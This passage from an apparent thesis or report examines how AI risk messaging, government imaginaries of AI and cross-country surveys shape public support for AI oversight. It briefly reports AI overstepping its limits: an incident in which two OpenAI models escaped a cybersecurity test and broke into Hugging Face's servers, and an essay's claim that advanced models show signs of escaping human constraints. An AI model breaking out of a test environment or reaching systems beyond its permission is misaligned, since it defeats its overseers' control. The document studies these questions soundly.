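The audience was also far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. People who attend an event about a book with that title are usually already interested in its argument. Some may also have given higher numbers out of politeness, even though the survey was anonymous. The study had no comparison group, and Soares co-wrote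 the paper. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits. They did not ask about any specific policy, so the survey cannot show whether the people who became more worried also wanted audits or a pause.

### Do extinction stories fail to mobilise people?

Some people who take extinction risk seriously think campaigners should talk about other dangers of AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation and three co-authors, gives three psychological reasons. People push away reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of rapidly self-improving AI seems unreal. And they engage most with dangers they can connect to their own lives, which is easier with a lost job than with a superintelligent machine.

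Hoes and Gilardi's results do not fit well with the idea that people push such warnings away, because their readers became more convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe. But Trippenbach and co-authors care about whether people act on a warning, which is different from whether they believe it. They also have to explain why *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war, was what they consider a success. They say this is because people in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the Second World War.

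They tested their view in October 2025 on 1,063 Americans, using a method called *maximum difference scaling*. Respondents saw four messages at a time, from a set of 18 on six themes, and picked the most and the least compelling. They did this 15 times. Overall, respondents found messages about jobs most compelling, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk least compelling.

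This is good evidence that most Americans find other messages more compelling, but it doesn't show that extinction messages fail. Respondents had to name a most and a least compelling message each time, even if all 18 would have moved them to protest or none moved them at all. The method therefore ranks messages against one another without measuring how compelling any of them is on its own. The study also had no group that saw no message, and it didn't observe whether respondents did anything afterwards.

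The wording of individual messages also matters. Mental health scored poorly largely because of one odd message about an AI therapist, and without it the theme was average. Each theme had only three messages, so better wording might have changed the ranking of themes. In focus groups, people who cared a great deal about jobs rarely connected the danger with politics and thought it was up to them to retrain.

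A British trial came closer to measuring action. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, ran the randomised study with 3,467 adults in March 2026. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

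This study supports the claim more strongly because it asked people about taking action, and some then signed a petition. But the index seems to be relative, because the top harm scored exactly 100. Extinction's score of 14 therefore ranks it last but does not show that the warning had no effect. The petition figure covers the whole study, so it does not show which harm persuaded people to sign.

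The LessWrong post adds that only about 300 people came to a London march in February 2026, which it describes as the biggest protest yet by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk. A petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures, though signing a petition takes much less time than marching. The turnout is also disputed, since a participant writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) put it in the "thousands". PauseAI organised the march with two other groups, and some marchers presumably came for reasons other than extinction risk.

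The evidence on the other side is weak. In a small pilot study by Noah Wilson, participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, and 80 per cent then said they had become more supportive of federal AI regulation. But people are poor judges of how much their opinions have changed, and after reading a warning it is obvious which answer the researcher hopes for. Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI policies and willingness to sign a petition for responsible AI development, which would be much better evidence, but the main text of their article does not report those results.

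Campaigners also need to consider what people would demand once mobilised. The pessimistic statement in Battiston and colleagues' experiment made participants 12 points more likely to mention job losses when they explained their views. A movement built on that worry may win retraining schemes or a tax on robots without changing how advanced models are tested. The LessWrong post argues, however, that narrow campaigns can produce broad rules. In Britain, the death of the teenager Molly Russell turned attention to the design of social media, and the Online Safety Act that followed went far beyond her case. The post also argues that the same tests, incident reports and independent inspectors are useful against many kinds of harm, but concedes that this is its least proven claim.

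Campaigners have good reason to expect a larger audience for messages about jobs, children or the environment than for messages about extinction. They have much less reason to think that extinction warnings have no effect, or that the larger audience would support the same overseer.

### How long the effects last

Most of these experiments measured opinions within minutes of reading. Battiston and colleagues resurveyed 2,991 of their participants about two months later, and the differences between the groups had disappeared. People who had read the pessimistic statement were no more likely than others to want politicians to intervene.

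The follow-up was probably large enough to detect the original effect of 6.7 points, but it could easily have missed an effect half that size. In the meantime, Donald Trump had also won the American presidential election and the German government had collapsed. Either event could have masked the effect of a few paragraphs by a fictional politician.

Margalit and Raviv found that the effect of expert commentary was still present days later. Information may have a longer effect than a change of mood, because people can remember a fact about racial bias after forgetting who told them. Battiston and colleagues explain their own result similarly, citing earlier research in which information had more lasting effects than priming. But this explanation is still a guess, because an effect that lasts days may not last months, and the two studies differed in their subjects, texts and participants.

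If it is right, an overseer should not expect a warning to influence people for long. Parliament may take years to pass a law on safety testing, and the first unwelcome decision under it may come years later. The people who have to accept that decision will have forgotten the article that worried them, unless someone has kept explaining what the tests are for.

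## How governments and public debate in different countries picture AI

A government can repeat its picture of AI for years in speeches, strategies and budgets, whereas most readers see a news article only once. Governments also decide who may oversee AI developers. If they picture AI differently, and each picture makes a different overseer seem natural, comparing countries might show how these pictures relate to the institutions that oversee AI.

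### One plot, four futures

*Talking AI into Being* (2021) compares 14 official documents on AI from China, the United States, France and Germany, published between 2017 and 2021. The documents include China's national development plan, a speech by President Emmanuel Macron and the record of a White House summit with industry. Bareis and Katzenbach listed the themes that recurred across all the documents, then worked out how those themes formed a story.

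All four governments tell much the same story. They first claim that AI is coming whatever anyone does, either as a complete break with the past or as the latest in a line of revolutions. At the summit, a White House official placed it after American oil and American medicine. They then warn that a nation that falls behind will lose its prosperity and perhaps its security. According to a German strategy paper, "the fast beat the slow" in this phase of digitalisation. Finally, they argue that because the future is uncertain, leaders must step in and guide the country through it.

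Bareis and Katzenbach find the story's ending somewhat inconsistent with its beginning, because leaders have little to decide if the technology is unstoppable. But the two can be reconciled, since a town that knows a flood is coming still has to decide where to put the sandbags. The story leaves out the choice of whether to adopt AI at all, or how quickly. A government that tells this story can promise safety tests or a strict law without contradicting itself, since both affect how AI arrives, but it would find a pause much harder to explain.

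The four governments promised futures that had less in common. Germany wanted AI for its factories, under the label "AI made in Germany", and self-determination for every citizen. Macron promised a humanist AI for medicine and the environment, and warned that technology could become a form of control. The Trump administration of the time promised better jobs and stronger industry through the free market, and saw its task as removing barriers. The Chinese government expected AI to keep order. Its plan describes systems that warn of threats to public safety and "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner". The Chinese state would therefore be one of the main users of the technology it oversees.

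Bareis and Katzenbach argue that a government helps to bring about the future it describes. It announces a vision, then funds research and writes rules to match, and companies and universities plan around the funding. After a few years, changing course would waste the investment and embarrass the politicians who promised results, so what was once optional becomes an obligation. They call this *lock-in*, but they say only that it might happen, and they expect resistance, patent disputes and changes of government to get in the way.

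They were right to hedge, because they studied governments' promises but not their spending. American policy has since changed with the presidency, as the executive orders of 2023 and 2025 show. A better test of lock-in would be whether visions that governments funded heavily outlasted those governments more often than visions they only announced.

### Disagreement inside each country

A government strategy will naturally contain one official vision, while interviews with people in different jobs are more likely to reveal several. In a 2025 study that became a chapter of Richter's thesis, Richter, Christian Katzenbach and Jing Zeng interviewed 40 experts (12 in Germany, 18 in the United States and 10 in China) for 30 to 60 minutes each. For each interview, they noted who was promoting which future, what kind of AI it involved, and for whom it was desirable. They then identified three dominant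 imaginaries per country.

| Germany | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| A race for digital sovereignty, which Germany enters with well-made rules | A race for global dominance | AI as a trustworthy solution to problems such as inequality and crime |
| AI as a tool under human control | AI as the key technology of the future, with companies at the centre of regulation | China as a "stumbling AI superpower" |
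| Cooperation across borders to stay competitive | AI as a tool that does good or harm depending on its users | A technology culture that prefers quick returns to lasting progress |

Richter and co-authors argue that groups within a country promote competing futures for AI, so a nation does not have a single view of it. In the United States, the government and industry lobbyists promote the AI race, while academics, campaign groups, journalists and some researchers inside technology companies respond that AI is only a tool. One of them said, "A hammer does nothing." The same person may hold two views. Staff at large American companies talk about AI in public but about specific types of model at work, and people who move between universities, companies and campaign groups do not always know whose opinion they are giving.

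The groups also disagree about who should oversee AI. German industry wants separate rules for separate uses of AI and complains that European law is too general. American companies want to do much of the regulating themselves. Chinese interviewees mostly looked to the central government, but some called existing ethics work cosmetic. Several admired the European Union's data protection law, which one described as a "perfect protocol". Interviewees in all three countries feared being left behind, and Richter and co-authors observe that companies use this fear to win money and favourable rules.

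The study establishes that insiders disagree, but it is weaker on how the countries differ. The researchers interviewed no Chinese campaign groups or journalists. The journalists they approached declined, since most work for state-owned media and have to be careful with foreign researchers. Government is one of the sectors under study, but the published breakdown of interviewees has no column for it. Some of the nine imaginaries also fit the term badly. An imaginary is supposed to be a vision of a desirable future with institutions behind it, but one of the nine is a complaint that Chinese investors chase quick profits.

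### Three official pictures from late 2026

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). Qing Yuan warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. This warning takes up one sentence of a long essay, after mentions of deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan gives more space to inequality between countries, citing World Bank figures that a few rich countries own 87 per cent of large models.

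Eleven days later, the editors posted the part of the essay containing the sentence on the journal's website as a separate article, Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"). The China analyst Matt Sheehan considers the sentence the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). jacquesthibs also notes that the essay does not call for slowing down, and that some readers may take it for the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy. Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of these risks before the essay appeared, The Straits Times reported in September in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

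Qing Yuan wants states to oversee AI. Each should choose the system that suits it, without pressure to adopt a single model, and they should coordinate through the United Nations and the World AI Cooperation Organization, founded in Shanghai in 2026. This would leave the party-state in charge in China. Qing Yuan mentions audits only to regret that countries don't recognise one another's standards, and does not suggest that auditors should be independent of the government. Although Qing Yuan warns that AI may escape control, he also recommends using it to monitor risks, test safety and respond to emergencies, which keeps the 2017 plan's picture of AI as an instrument of order.

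Prime Minister Andy Burnham described a similar danger to a British parliamentary committee on 30 November. The AI Security Institute had written to him that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to control it, though it was "highly uncertain". According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and will seek a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. He said that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future.

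In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript published by a member of the committee, the prime minister lists four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent verification and AI for good. The independent experts might even work inside AI companies' laboratories. Of the three official pictures, Burnham's comes closest to the "containment" that Jasanoff and Kim found in American nuclear policy. For now, though, the institute is offering companies its help, and signing the compact is voluntary.

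American officials have mostly described AI as a contest between countries. The government's website *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* describes a "race to achieve global dominance" and says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards. On this view, a country earns the right to make the rules by winning, so strict early rules would be self-defeating. The government's role is to remove obstacles for the firms that develop AI. In *Trump sees the China threat*, Congressman Babin (2026) wrote that the race depended on "smart policy, not government control".

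President Trump applied the same logic to safety on 13 September, a day after the head of Anthropic called for a slowdown. He thought that winning would itself help to address the risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reports that he blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". Two weeks later he signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) proclaimed "The Era of Super Intelligence", using nearly the same term as MIRI uses for the machines it expects to destroy humanity. The government's website then changed one of its listed top priorities from leading the world in AI to leading it in "SI". The new wording appears beside the White House's *President Trump Delivers Historic Investment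 in American Technological Dominance* (2026), which is about the expansion of a chip factory in Arizona.

Even this picture was less fixed than it looked. jacquesthibs reports that on 20 November, after meeting the Chinese president, Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Ten days later, Burnham used the word "guardrails" and credited it to Trump.

Qing Yuan and Burnham fear nearly the same thing but propose different overseers, and each proposal resembles the political system its writer lives under. The proposal from a one-party state is that governments should not interfere with one another's rules, while the one from a parliamentary democracy calls for oversight by elected governments advised by experts. Fear of runaway AI may have led both to call for oversight, but it evidently did not settle who should provide it.

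Zhong Yan's (钟言, 2026) *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), a July 2026 commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, shows how an image from film can serve a national argument. It discusses an incident in which two OpenAI models escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The commentary compares the models to a student who raids the teacher's office for the answers, and quotes Americans who saw the incident as a rehearsal for *The Terminator*. It then faults the United States for leaving AI to the market and the European Union for regulating too strictly, though an American campaigner could use the same film to argue for European rules.

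### Does Japan simply welcome robots?

Writers often explain differences between countries by culture, usually with Japan as the example. In this account, Americans fear robots because they grew up with the Terminator. The Japanese are more comfortable with them because they grew up with friendly robots like Doraemon and Astro Boy, and because in Shinto, a Japanese religious tradition, objects can have spirits. Scholars sometimes repeat a version of this. Richter and co-authors, for example, assume that East Asia has historically been more positive about technology, and cite a study of newspaper coverage of robots.

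*Imagining AI* (2023), edited by Cave and Dihal, collects accounts of how different parts of the world see intelligent machines. In one chapter, Hirofumi Katsuno and Daniel White describe Japanese engineers who try to build robots with *kokoro*, a word that covers heart, mind and feeling. The chapter is partly about what they call "the politics of cultural difference". Engineers and companies work to make robots distinctively Japanese, keeping in mind what audiences expect of Japan, so an ancient tradition cannot fully explain the robots' character.

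Japanese fiction doesn't fit the cliché well either. A Tokyo theatre staged Čapek's play about rebellious robots in 1924. Astro Boy's inventor builds him to replace a dead son, then sells him to a circus. Many of the Astro Boy stories are about people who mistreat robots. In the film *Ghost in the Shell* (1995), a program that government officials secretly created for hacking becomes self-aware, escapes and asks for political asylum.

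People may also like robots in stories but dislike them at work. In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright describes a nursing home where staff tried care robots and largely gave them up because the machines created extra work. One nursing home proves little about a country, but if Japanese people loved robots as much as is often claimed, that should have helped the robots gain acceptance there.

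In another chapter of *Imagining AI*, Bing Song argues that Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist thinkers place humans within nature, not above it, which helps to explain why the idea of machines surpassing people has caused less alarm in China. This may be true of many Chinese philosophers, but three years later the Chinese Communist Party's main theory journal warned about AI's risk to human survival. New AI models and competition with the United States can explain such a quick change better than a long tradition can.

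### Whose pictures these are

Officials and experts produced nearly all of this evidence, so it does not show what the public believes. In the United States, the government talks about winning, but voters in the Fox News poll preferred careful development to a race with China.

The gap is harder to measure in China, where few people will contradict the party's journal in public. One of the Chinese experts told Richter and co-authors that people trust companies with their data because the law is strict and the police pursue internet crime. That may be right, but it is one expert's impression of public opinion. National surveys collect people's own answers, although respondents in an authoritarian state may also be careful about what they tell a stranger.

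## Surveys and experiments across countries

Most research on what the public thinks about AI covers one country at a time, often the United States. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviews 251 studies, of which about 28 per cent were on the United States and only about 10 per cent compared countries. Comparisons are useful because the Chinese, British and American governments picture AI so differently. If people absorb their own government's picture, respondents in the three countries should want different kinds of oversight.

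### Three choices in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. Respondents first rated their agreement that AI requires regulation on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.3, ranging from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China.

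Each participant then saw nine pairs of proposals, three each for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The proposals varied in three features: whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. For example, one pair might contrast a government's national safety rules with an international scheme by technology firms to promote innovation. Participants picked the proposal they preferred and then rated both. Because the features varied at random, the researchers could work out how much each one affected a proposal's chance of being chosen.

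Participants chose safety proposals 12.5 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. One proposal in each pair has to win, so the average is 50 per cent, and the gap means that safety proposals won about 56 per cent of the time and innovation proposals about 44. This understates the preference, because in about 43 per cent of pairs both proposals had the same purpose. When both were about safety, for example, one safety proposal had to win and the other had to lose. If *w* is the percentage of direct contests that safety won, then

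0.43 × 50 + 0.57 × *w* = 56.3

and *w* is about 61 per cent. By the same calculation, governments beat firms, and international rules beat national ones, in between 52 and 53 per cent of direct contests.

The table shows each preference by country in percentage points. A minus sign means people leaned the other way, and brackets mark results that are not significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The last column gives the result of the calculation above for each country.

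| Country | Safety over innovation | Governments over firms | International over national | Direct contests won by safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 69% |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 68% |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | (0.4) | 65% |
| South Africa | 14.2 | (−3.0) | 7.0 | 62% |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 | 58% |
| India | (3.0) | (1.6) | 5.4 | 53% |
| China | (1.3) | 10.5 | −4.0 | 51% |

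The Chinese result on safety is close to a true zero. The plausible range for the advantage is zero to just under 3 points, and even the top of that range is far below the German figure. The Indian result is less certain, ranging from zero to about 6 points. Only 5 per cent of the Indian participants had little schooling, so the survey company gave some answers up to 17 times the normal weight to represent people like them. Without weights, the preference for safety is statistically significant in both countries.

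The preference for safety looks fairly firm. It was between 12 and 14 points in all three areas and did not depend on which area came first. The preference for governments over firms is much less firm. It was only about half a point for the workplace, and it was 4 points stronger in the second set of pairs and 3 points stronger in the third than in the first. Since the average across all three sets was only 2.9 points, participants can hardly have had a preference at the start. They also chose the proposal that came first on the screen 56 per cent of the time, so a proposal's position mattered more than whether a government or a firm had developed it.

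Participants' separate ratings of the proposals differed only slightly from one another. The most popular combination, international safety rules developed by governments, scored about 4.8 out of 7. The least popular, national rules developed by firms to promote innovation, scored about 4.5, still above the midpoint. Participants had a favourite but seemed willing to accept the alternative. They had nothing to lose either way, because no proposal took away or delayed a product.

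### Who wants rules, and who wants safety first

Neither political ideology nor trust in government predicted whether people thought AI requires regulation. People with high trust in their government scored only 0.12 points higher on the seven-point scale than people with low trust, a difference that could be due to chance. Trust mattered more for the choice of overseer, since people who trusted their government leaned more towards government rules. This is a reason to treat support for a rule and trust in the overseer as separate steps between stories about AI and acceptance of oversight.

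Perceived risk predicted support. People who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than people who saw it mainly as an opportunity, and more often put safety ahead of innovation, both consistent with the frightening-image theory. But the most educated participants also scored 0.66 points higher than the least educated, and those 65 and over scored 0.60 points higher than those under 35. Fear is therefore one source of support among several. Together, all the measured characteristics explain about 15 per cent of the differences in support between people.

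Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" participants, who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 who had none of these. The elite group's preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for governments over firms was 8.6 points stronger. The groups did not differ significantly on international rules. If this holds up, the sort of people who write AI rules care less about safety than the public does.

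However, part of the gap may reflect differences between countries. Forty-eight per cent of the Indian participants and 35 per cent of the Chinese counted as high earners, compared with about 13 per cent of the Germans, British and Americans. An elite group drawn from all seven countries would then contain disproportionately many Indians and Chinese. India and China have the weakest preference for safety, and China has the strongest preference for government. A pooled comparison could therefore show both differences even if managers and manual workers within each country agreed.

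### Optimism about science

In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) cover more countries but ask a broader question, whether AI is good or bad for humanity. They used provisional data on 40,960 people in 24 countries from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey of beliefs. Only the United States and South Africa were also in the conjoint experiment. Of the respondents who took a side, 57 per cent said AI was good for humanity. Almost 12 per cent of the full sample had never heard of AI.

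To find out what predicts a favourable view of AI, Flanders and Nungsari trained a computer model on people's answers to the survey's other questions. Given one person who thinks AI is good and one who thinks it is bad, the model correctly identifies which is which about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The most useful answer was whether science and technology make the world better. In ten analyses of each country, each using a different subset of respondents, this answer ranked among the ten best predictors at least once in all 24 countries and at least half the time in 20 of them. Without it, the model still scored 75 per cent, because other answers carry much of the same information.

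This result may mean that people who grew up with a vision of progress through science extend it to AI, even if they know no stories about AI. If so, researchers who study sociotechnical imaginaries by counting films will miss a source of attitudes to AI. The result may also arise because the two questions are similar, since each asks whether a kind of technology does good. Flanders and Nungsari consider the questions related but distinct, and they grant that one survey question cannot capture an imaginary.

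They also sorted respondents into eleven groups by values and social position, without using their views on AI. The share favourable to AI ranged only from 49 to 62 per cent across the groups, which suggests that attitudes to AI are not closely tied to worldview. The most favourable group was secular, liberal about private life and had little confidence in institutions, but three religious groups were within two points of it. The least favourable group was also religious and held strict views on family life.

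Group membership explains 0.7 per cent of the variation in people's answers. The share explained is the weighted sum of each group's squared distance from the average, divided by the total variation:

Σ *s*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *p*)² / *p*(1 − *p*)

Here *s*ₖ is a group's share of the sample, *p*ₖ is the share of that group with a favourable view, and *p* is the favourable share of the whole sample. The groups typically differ from the 57 per cent average by about 4 points, and 0.041² divided by 0.245 is about 0.007. Two people with nearly the same outlook on life can therefore easily disagree about AI.

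Flanders and Nungsari suggest two routes by which people might come to welcome AI. On the *stewardship* route, they trust their institutions to guide it. On the *substitution* route, they distrust their institutions and hope machines will replace them. For example, people who have to bribe a clerk for every permit may well prefer to deal with a computer.

The stewardship and substitution routes have opposite consequences for oversight. Someone on the stewardship route already accepts the authority that would oversee AI, while someone on the substitution route likes AI because they hope it will bypass that authority. In a poll, both would say that AI is good for humanity. The survey had no question about whether people wanted AI to replace anyone, so the routes remain hypotheses, and the indirect evidence is mixed. The most favourable group had little confidence in institutions, which fits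 substitution, but within that group, people with more confidence in institutions were more favourable, which fits stewardship.

### Stories about weapons in four countries

Bode et al. asked people directly whether popular culture had influenced their views on regulation. They used the polling firm YouGov to survey about 500 people in each of France, India, Japan and the United States in December 2022 and January 2023. They adapted four of Cave and Dihal's eight hopes and fears to military AI, as stories in which AI gives its makers smarter weapons, rises up against them, raises doubts about what it means to be human, or serves people as a friend and guardian.

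Most respondents knew the stories, and the one about smarter weapons was the best known in every country. Indians and Americans were the most familiar with them. The Japanese were the least sure, and 34 per cent of them said none of the four stories had influenced their thinking, compared with 9 per cent of Indians.

Fifty-seven per cent of Indians and 51 per cent of Americans said that portrayals of weaponised AI had influenced their views on whether to regulate it. So did 39 per cent of the French, while about half of the Japanese were unsure. When the researchers asked how, the most common reply was "I don't know", from 42 per cent of Americans, 50 per cent of Indians, 58 per cent of the French and 76 per cent of the Japanese. A few could explain it well. One French respondent said that the Swedish television series *Real Humans* had shown the need for laws against abuses by AI and by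 people. Most of those who argued for regulation never mentioned popular culture. (Another 15 per cent of the Indian answers were unusable, and some of these appeared to be the work of an AI system.)

Bode and her colleagues wisely decline to judge from such answers how far popular culture shapes attitudes to regulation. But the pattern across countries is some evidence against the idea that the stories simply turn people against autonomous weapons. Indians knew the stories well and reported the most influence. Yet in a 2020 Ipsos poll for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Bode et al. cite, India was the only country where a majority (56 per cent) supported such weapons. In Japan, where the stories seemed to matter least, 59 per cent opposed the weapons. Four countries are too few to settle the question, and Indians may have absorbed the hopeful version of the stories, since many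 said that AI was good for the army.

Many respondents, especially Americans, were afraid of people using AI for bad purposes, which was not one of the four stories. American polls from 2026 found the same priority. Bode et al. suspect that the Terminator has less influence than is widely assumed.

### Trust in one's own government

Polling firms and research institutes regularly rank countries by their attitudes to AI. In Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025), an average of 52 per cent across 30 countries were excited about products that use AI and 53 per cent were nervous about them, so some people must have been both. Cyprus Mail's *Emerging economies lead the way in AI trust, survey shows* (2025) reports that in a study by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, 83 per cent of respondents expected a wide range of benefits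 from AI, but 58 per cent considered it untrustworthy. People in emerging economies were more trusting and optimistic than people in rich ones.

The survey question most relevant to oversight is whether people trust their own government to regulate AI. *Public Opinion*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), gives a global average of 54 per cent. Singapore (81 per cent) and Indonesia (76 per cent) were far above it, and the United States was last at 31 per cent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which combines several international surveys, likewise finds that Southeast Asians are the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their governments to regulate it.

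Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries. More people trusted their own country and the European Union to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China. Futurism's *Désabusé et Méfiant* reports that a median of 55 per cent in the Pew survey had at least some trust in their own country to do so. In the United States, 44 per cent did and 47 per cent did not. That 44 per cent is 13 points higher than Stanford HAI's figure for the United States, although both surveys found similar levels of trust worldwide. The questions and answer options probably differed, so small gaps between countries in any one ranking mean little.

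American respondents ranked near the bottom on trust but third of seven in agreeing that AI requires regulation. American polls show the same combination. Singapore's 81 per cent is harder to interpret, because people who trust their government with most things will trust it with AI too.

### What else could explain the differences

Differences in how countries picture AI could explain these patterns, but other explanations fit at least as well. The next table compares the seven countries' preference for safety with three characteristics that Lundgren and Tallberg list: income group (from the World Bank), political system (from the V-Dem project), and AI ranking (from Tortoise Media).

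| Country | Safety over innovation | Income | Political system | Top ten in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | High | Liberal democracy | Yes |
| Germany | 21.0 | High | Liberal democracy | Yes |
| United States | 16.8 | High | Liberal democracy | Yes |
| South Africa | 14.2 | Upper-middle | Liberal democracy | No |
| Brazil | 9.3 | Upper-middle | Electoral democracy | No |
| India | (3.0) | Lower-middle | Electoral autocracy | Yes |
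| China | (1.3) | Upper-middle | Closed autocracy | Yes |

Income predicts the order of the countries fairly well, except for China, and political system predicts it perfectly. Economic growth also predicts it well, since India and China have been the fastest-growing of these economies and people there care least about putting safety first. Ipsos found something similar in its 30 countries, where excitement about AI correlated with expecting it to help the national economy. Regardless of the films they have seen, people who have watched new technology arrive together with higher wages have a good reason to welcome more of it.

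A country's position in the AI race explains little about its public's views on safety, because the two leaders, China and the United States, are far apart. It does fit the results on international rules, since these are the only two countries where the public doesn't clearly prefer such rules, perhaps because the leaders have the most to lose from them. Brazilians' slight preference for firms over governments may also have a local cause. Lundgren and Tallberg point to earlier research in which people turned to other bodies where the state was less able to govern complex matters.

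Familiarity with stories is a poor predictor of a preference for safety by comparison. Indians and Americans knew the stories about military AI best, but Americans preferred safety by 17 points and Indians by 3. The comparison is rough because the two surveys were three years apart and asked about different things, but it suggests that knowing the stories is not enough to produce a strong preference for safety.

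Some apparent differences in opinion may reflect how people answer surveys. Chinese participants in the conjoint experiment rated every proposal higher than other nationalities did, and Bode et al. cite research in which East Asians avoided extreme answers. Forced choices remove this problem, but inattention still pushes every measured preference towards zero. Fifty-three per cent of the Indian participants failed an attention check, the highest share of any country, so careless answers may have hidden some of India's preference for safety. Careless answers can't explain China's result, because only 31 per cent failed there.

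In poorer countries, online panels also reach people who are not typical of the population. Pew Research Center found that only 14 per cent of Indians had heard a lot about AI, compared with about half of Germans, and that awareness rises with national income. Yet Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, the summary of the Melbourne study, report that respondents in emerging economies describe themselves as having more AI training and literacy than those in advanced economies do. The surveys ask about different things, but they probably also reached different people. In the conjoint experiment, 58 per cent of the Indian participants had a high level of education, more than twice the German share.

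Seven countries are too few to separate the effects of income, growth, political system and the national picture of AI, which vary together. The individual results don't separate them either. People who see AI as risky put safety first, but either a national picture of AI or twenty years of rising wages could lower the sense of risk. Comparisons within a country would be more informative. Residents of a booming Chinese province and a declining one hear the same government describe the same future, so if only the first group ranks innovation as highly as safety, the economy is the better explanation. Repeating the survey would also help, because a picture that people take for granted should change more slowly than their economic prospects.

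### Publics and their governments

The results also show how closely each public agrees with its own government. The American government describes AI as a race and has relied heavily on companies to regulate themselves. Lundgren and Tallberg match this approach to a proposal for national rules made by firms to promote innovation. They estimate that Americans would choose such a proposal about 40 per cent of the time, making it one of the combinations they liked least. British participants wanted governments to make international safety rules, much as Andy Burnham proposed in a speech in November 2026. They answered nearly a year before his speech, so it can't have influenced them.

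Lundgren and Tallberg call the American case a misalignment and expect rules that match public preferences to win more trust and compliance. That is plausible, but their experiment did not test it. Even the least popular combination scored above the midpoint across the seven countries, so many people may tolerate rules they would not have chosen. The American case also counts against the idea that the public simply absorbs official visions, because American voters had heard about the race with China for years.

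Chinese participants seem to be the opposite case. They most liked national rules made by the government, and cared little whether the purpose was safety or innovation. This is close to the official view that each state should choose its own system. They may share that view, or they may have given the politically safe answer. The consent page said that two Swedish universities were running the research, and preferring "technology firms" to "government authorities" is a small political statement. The design gave participants some deniability, because they could have picked a firm's proposal for its other features. But on the direct question of whether AI requires regulation, the Chinese answers had the highest average and the least variation of any country.

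The sample is also a problem, because 46 per cent of the Chinese participants had a university-level education or expected to get one, a far higher share than in the population. Weighting should correct this, but every Chinese participant had a weight of at least 0.75, so this group still made up at least a third of the weighted sample. Villagers and older people with little schooling, who might see AI quite differently, therefore had little influence on the result.

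Other surveys provide little data for checking these answers. Bode et al. planned to include China and Russia, but YouGov did not receive legal approval from the authorities there, and China is not among the 24 countries in the World Values Survey data. Researchers who get permission could use a list experiment, in which people say how many of several statements they agree with but not which ones. A Chinese respondent could then include a preference for some other overseer in that count without revealing it to anyone.

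## Case studies: autonomous weapons, development pauses and independent audits

Survey respondents mostly judge overseers that don't exist yet. In real attempts at oversight, one can see who made the decisions and who objected. Three such attempts are the campaign against autonomous weapons, the calls to pause AI development, and the recent arrival of outside auditors inside AI companies. Abiri's principles suggest examining whether people in each case can see who makes the rules and understand the reasons, and whether those affected have a real chance to challenge a decision.

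Case studies can establish the order of events and the stories people told at the time, but they can't show that a story caused the outcome, because nobody can rerun a negotiation without that story. The order of events can still rule out some explanations.

### How campaigners handled the Terminator

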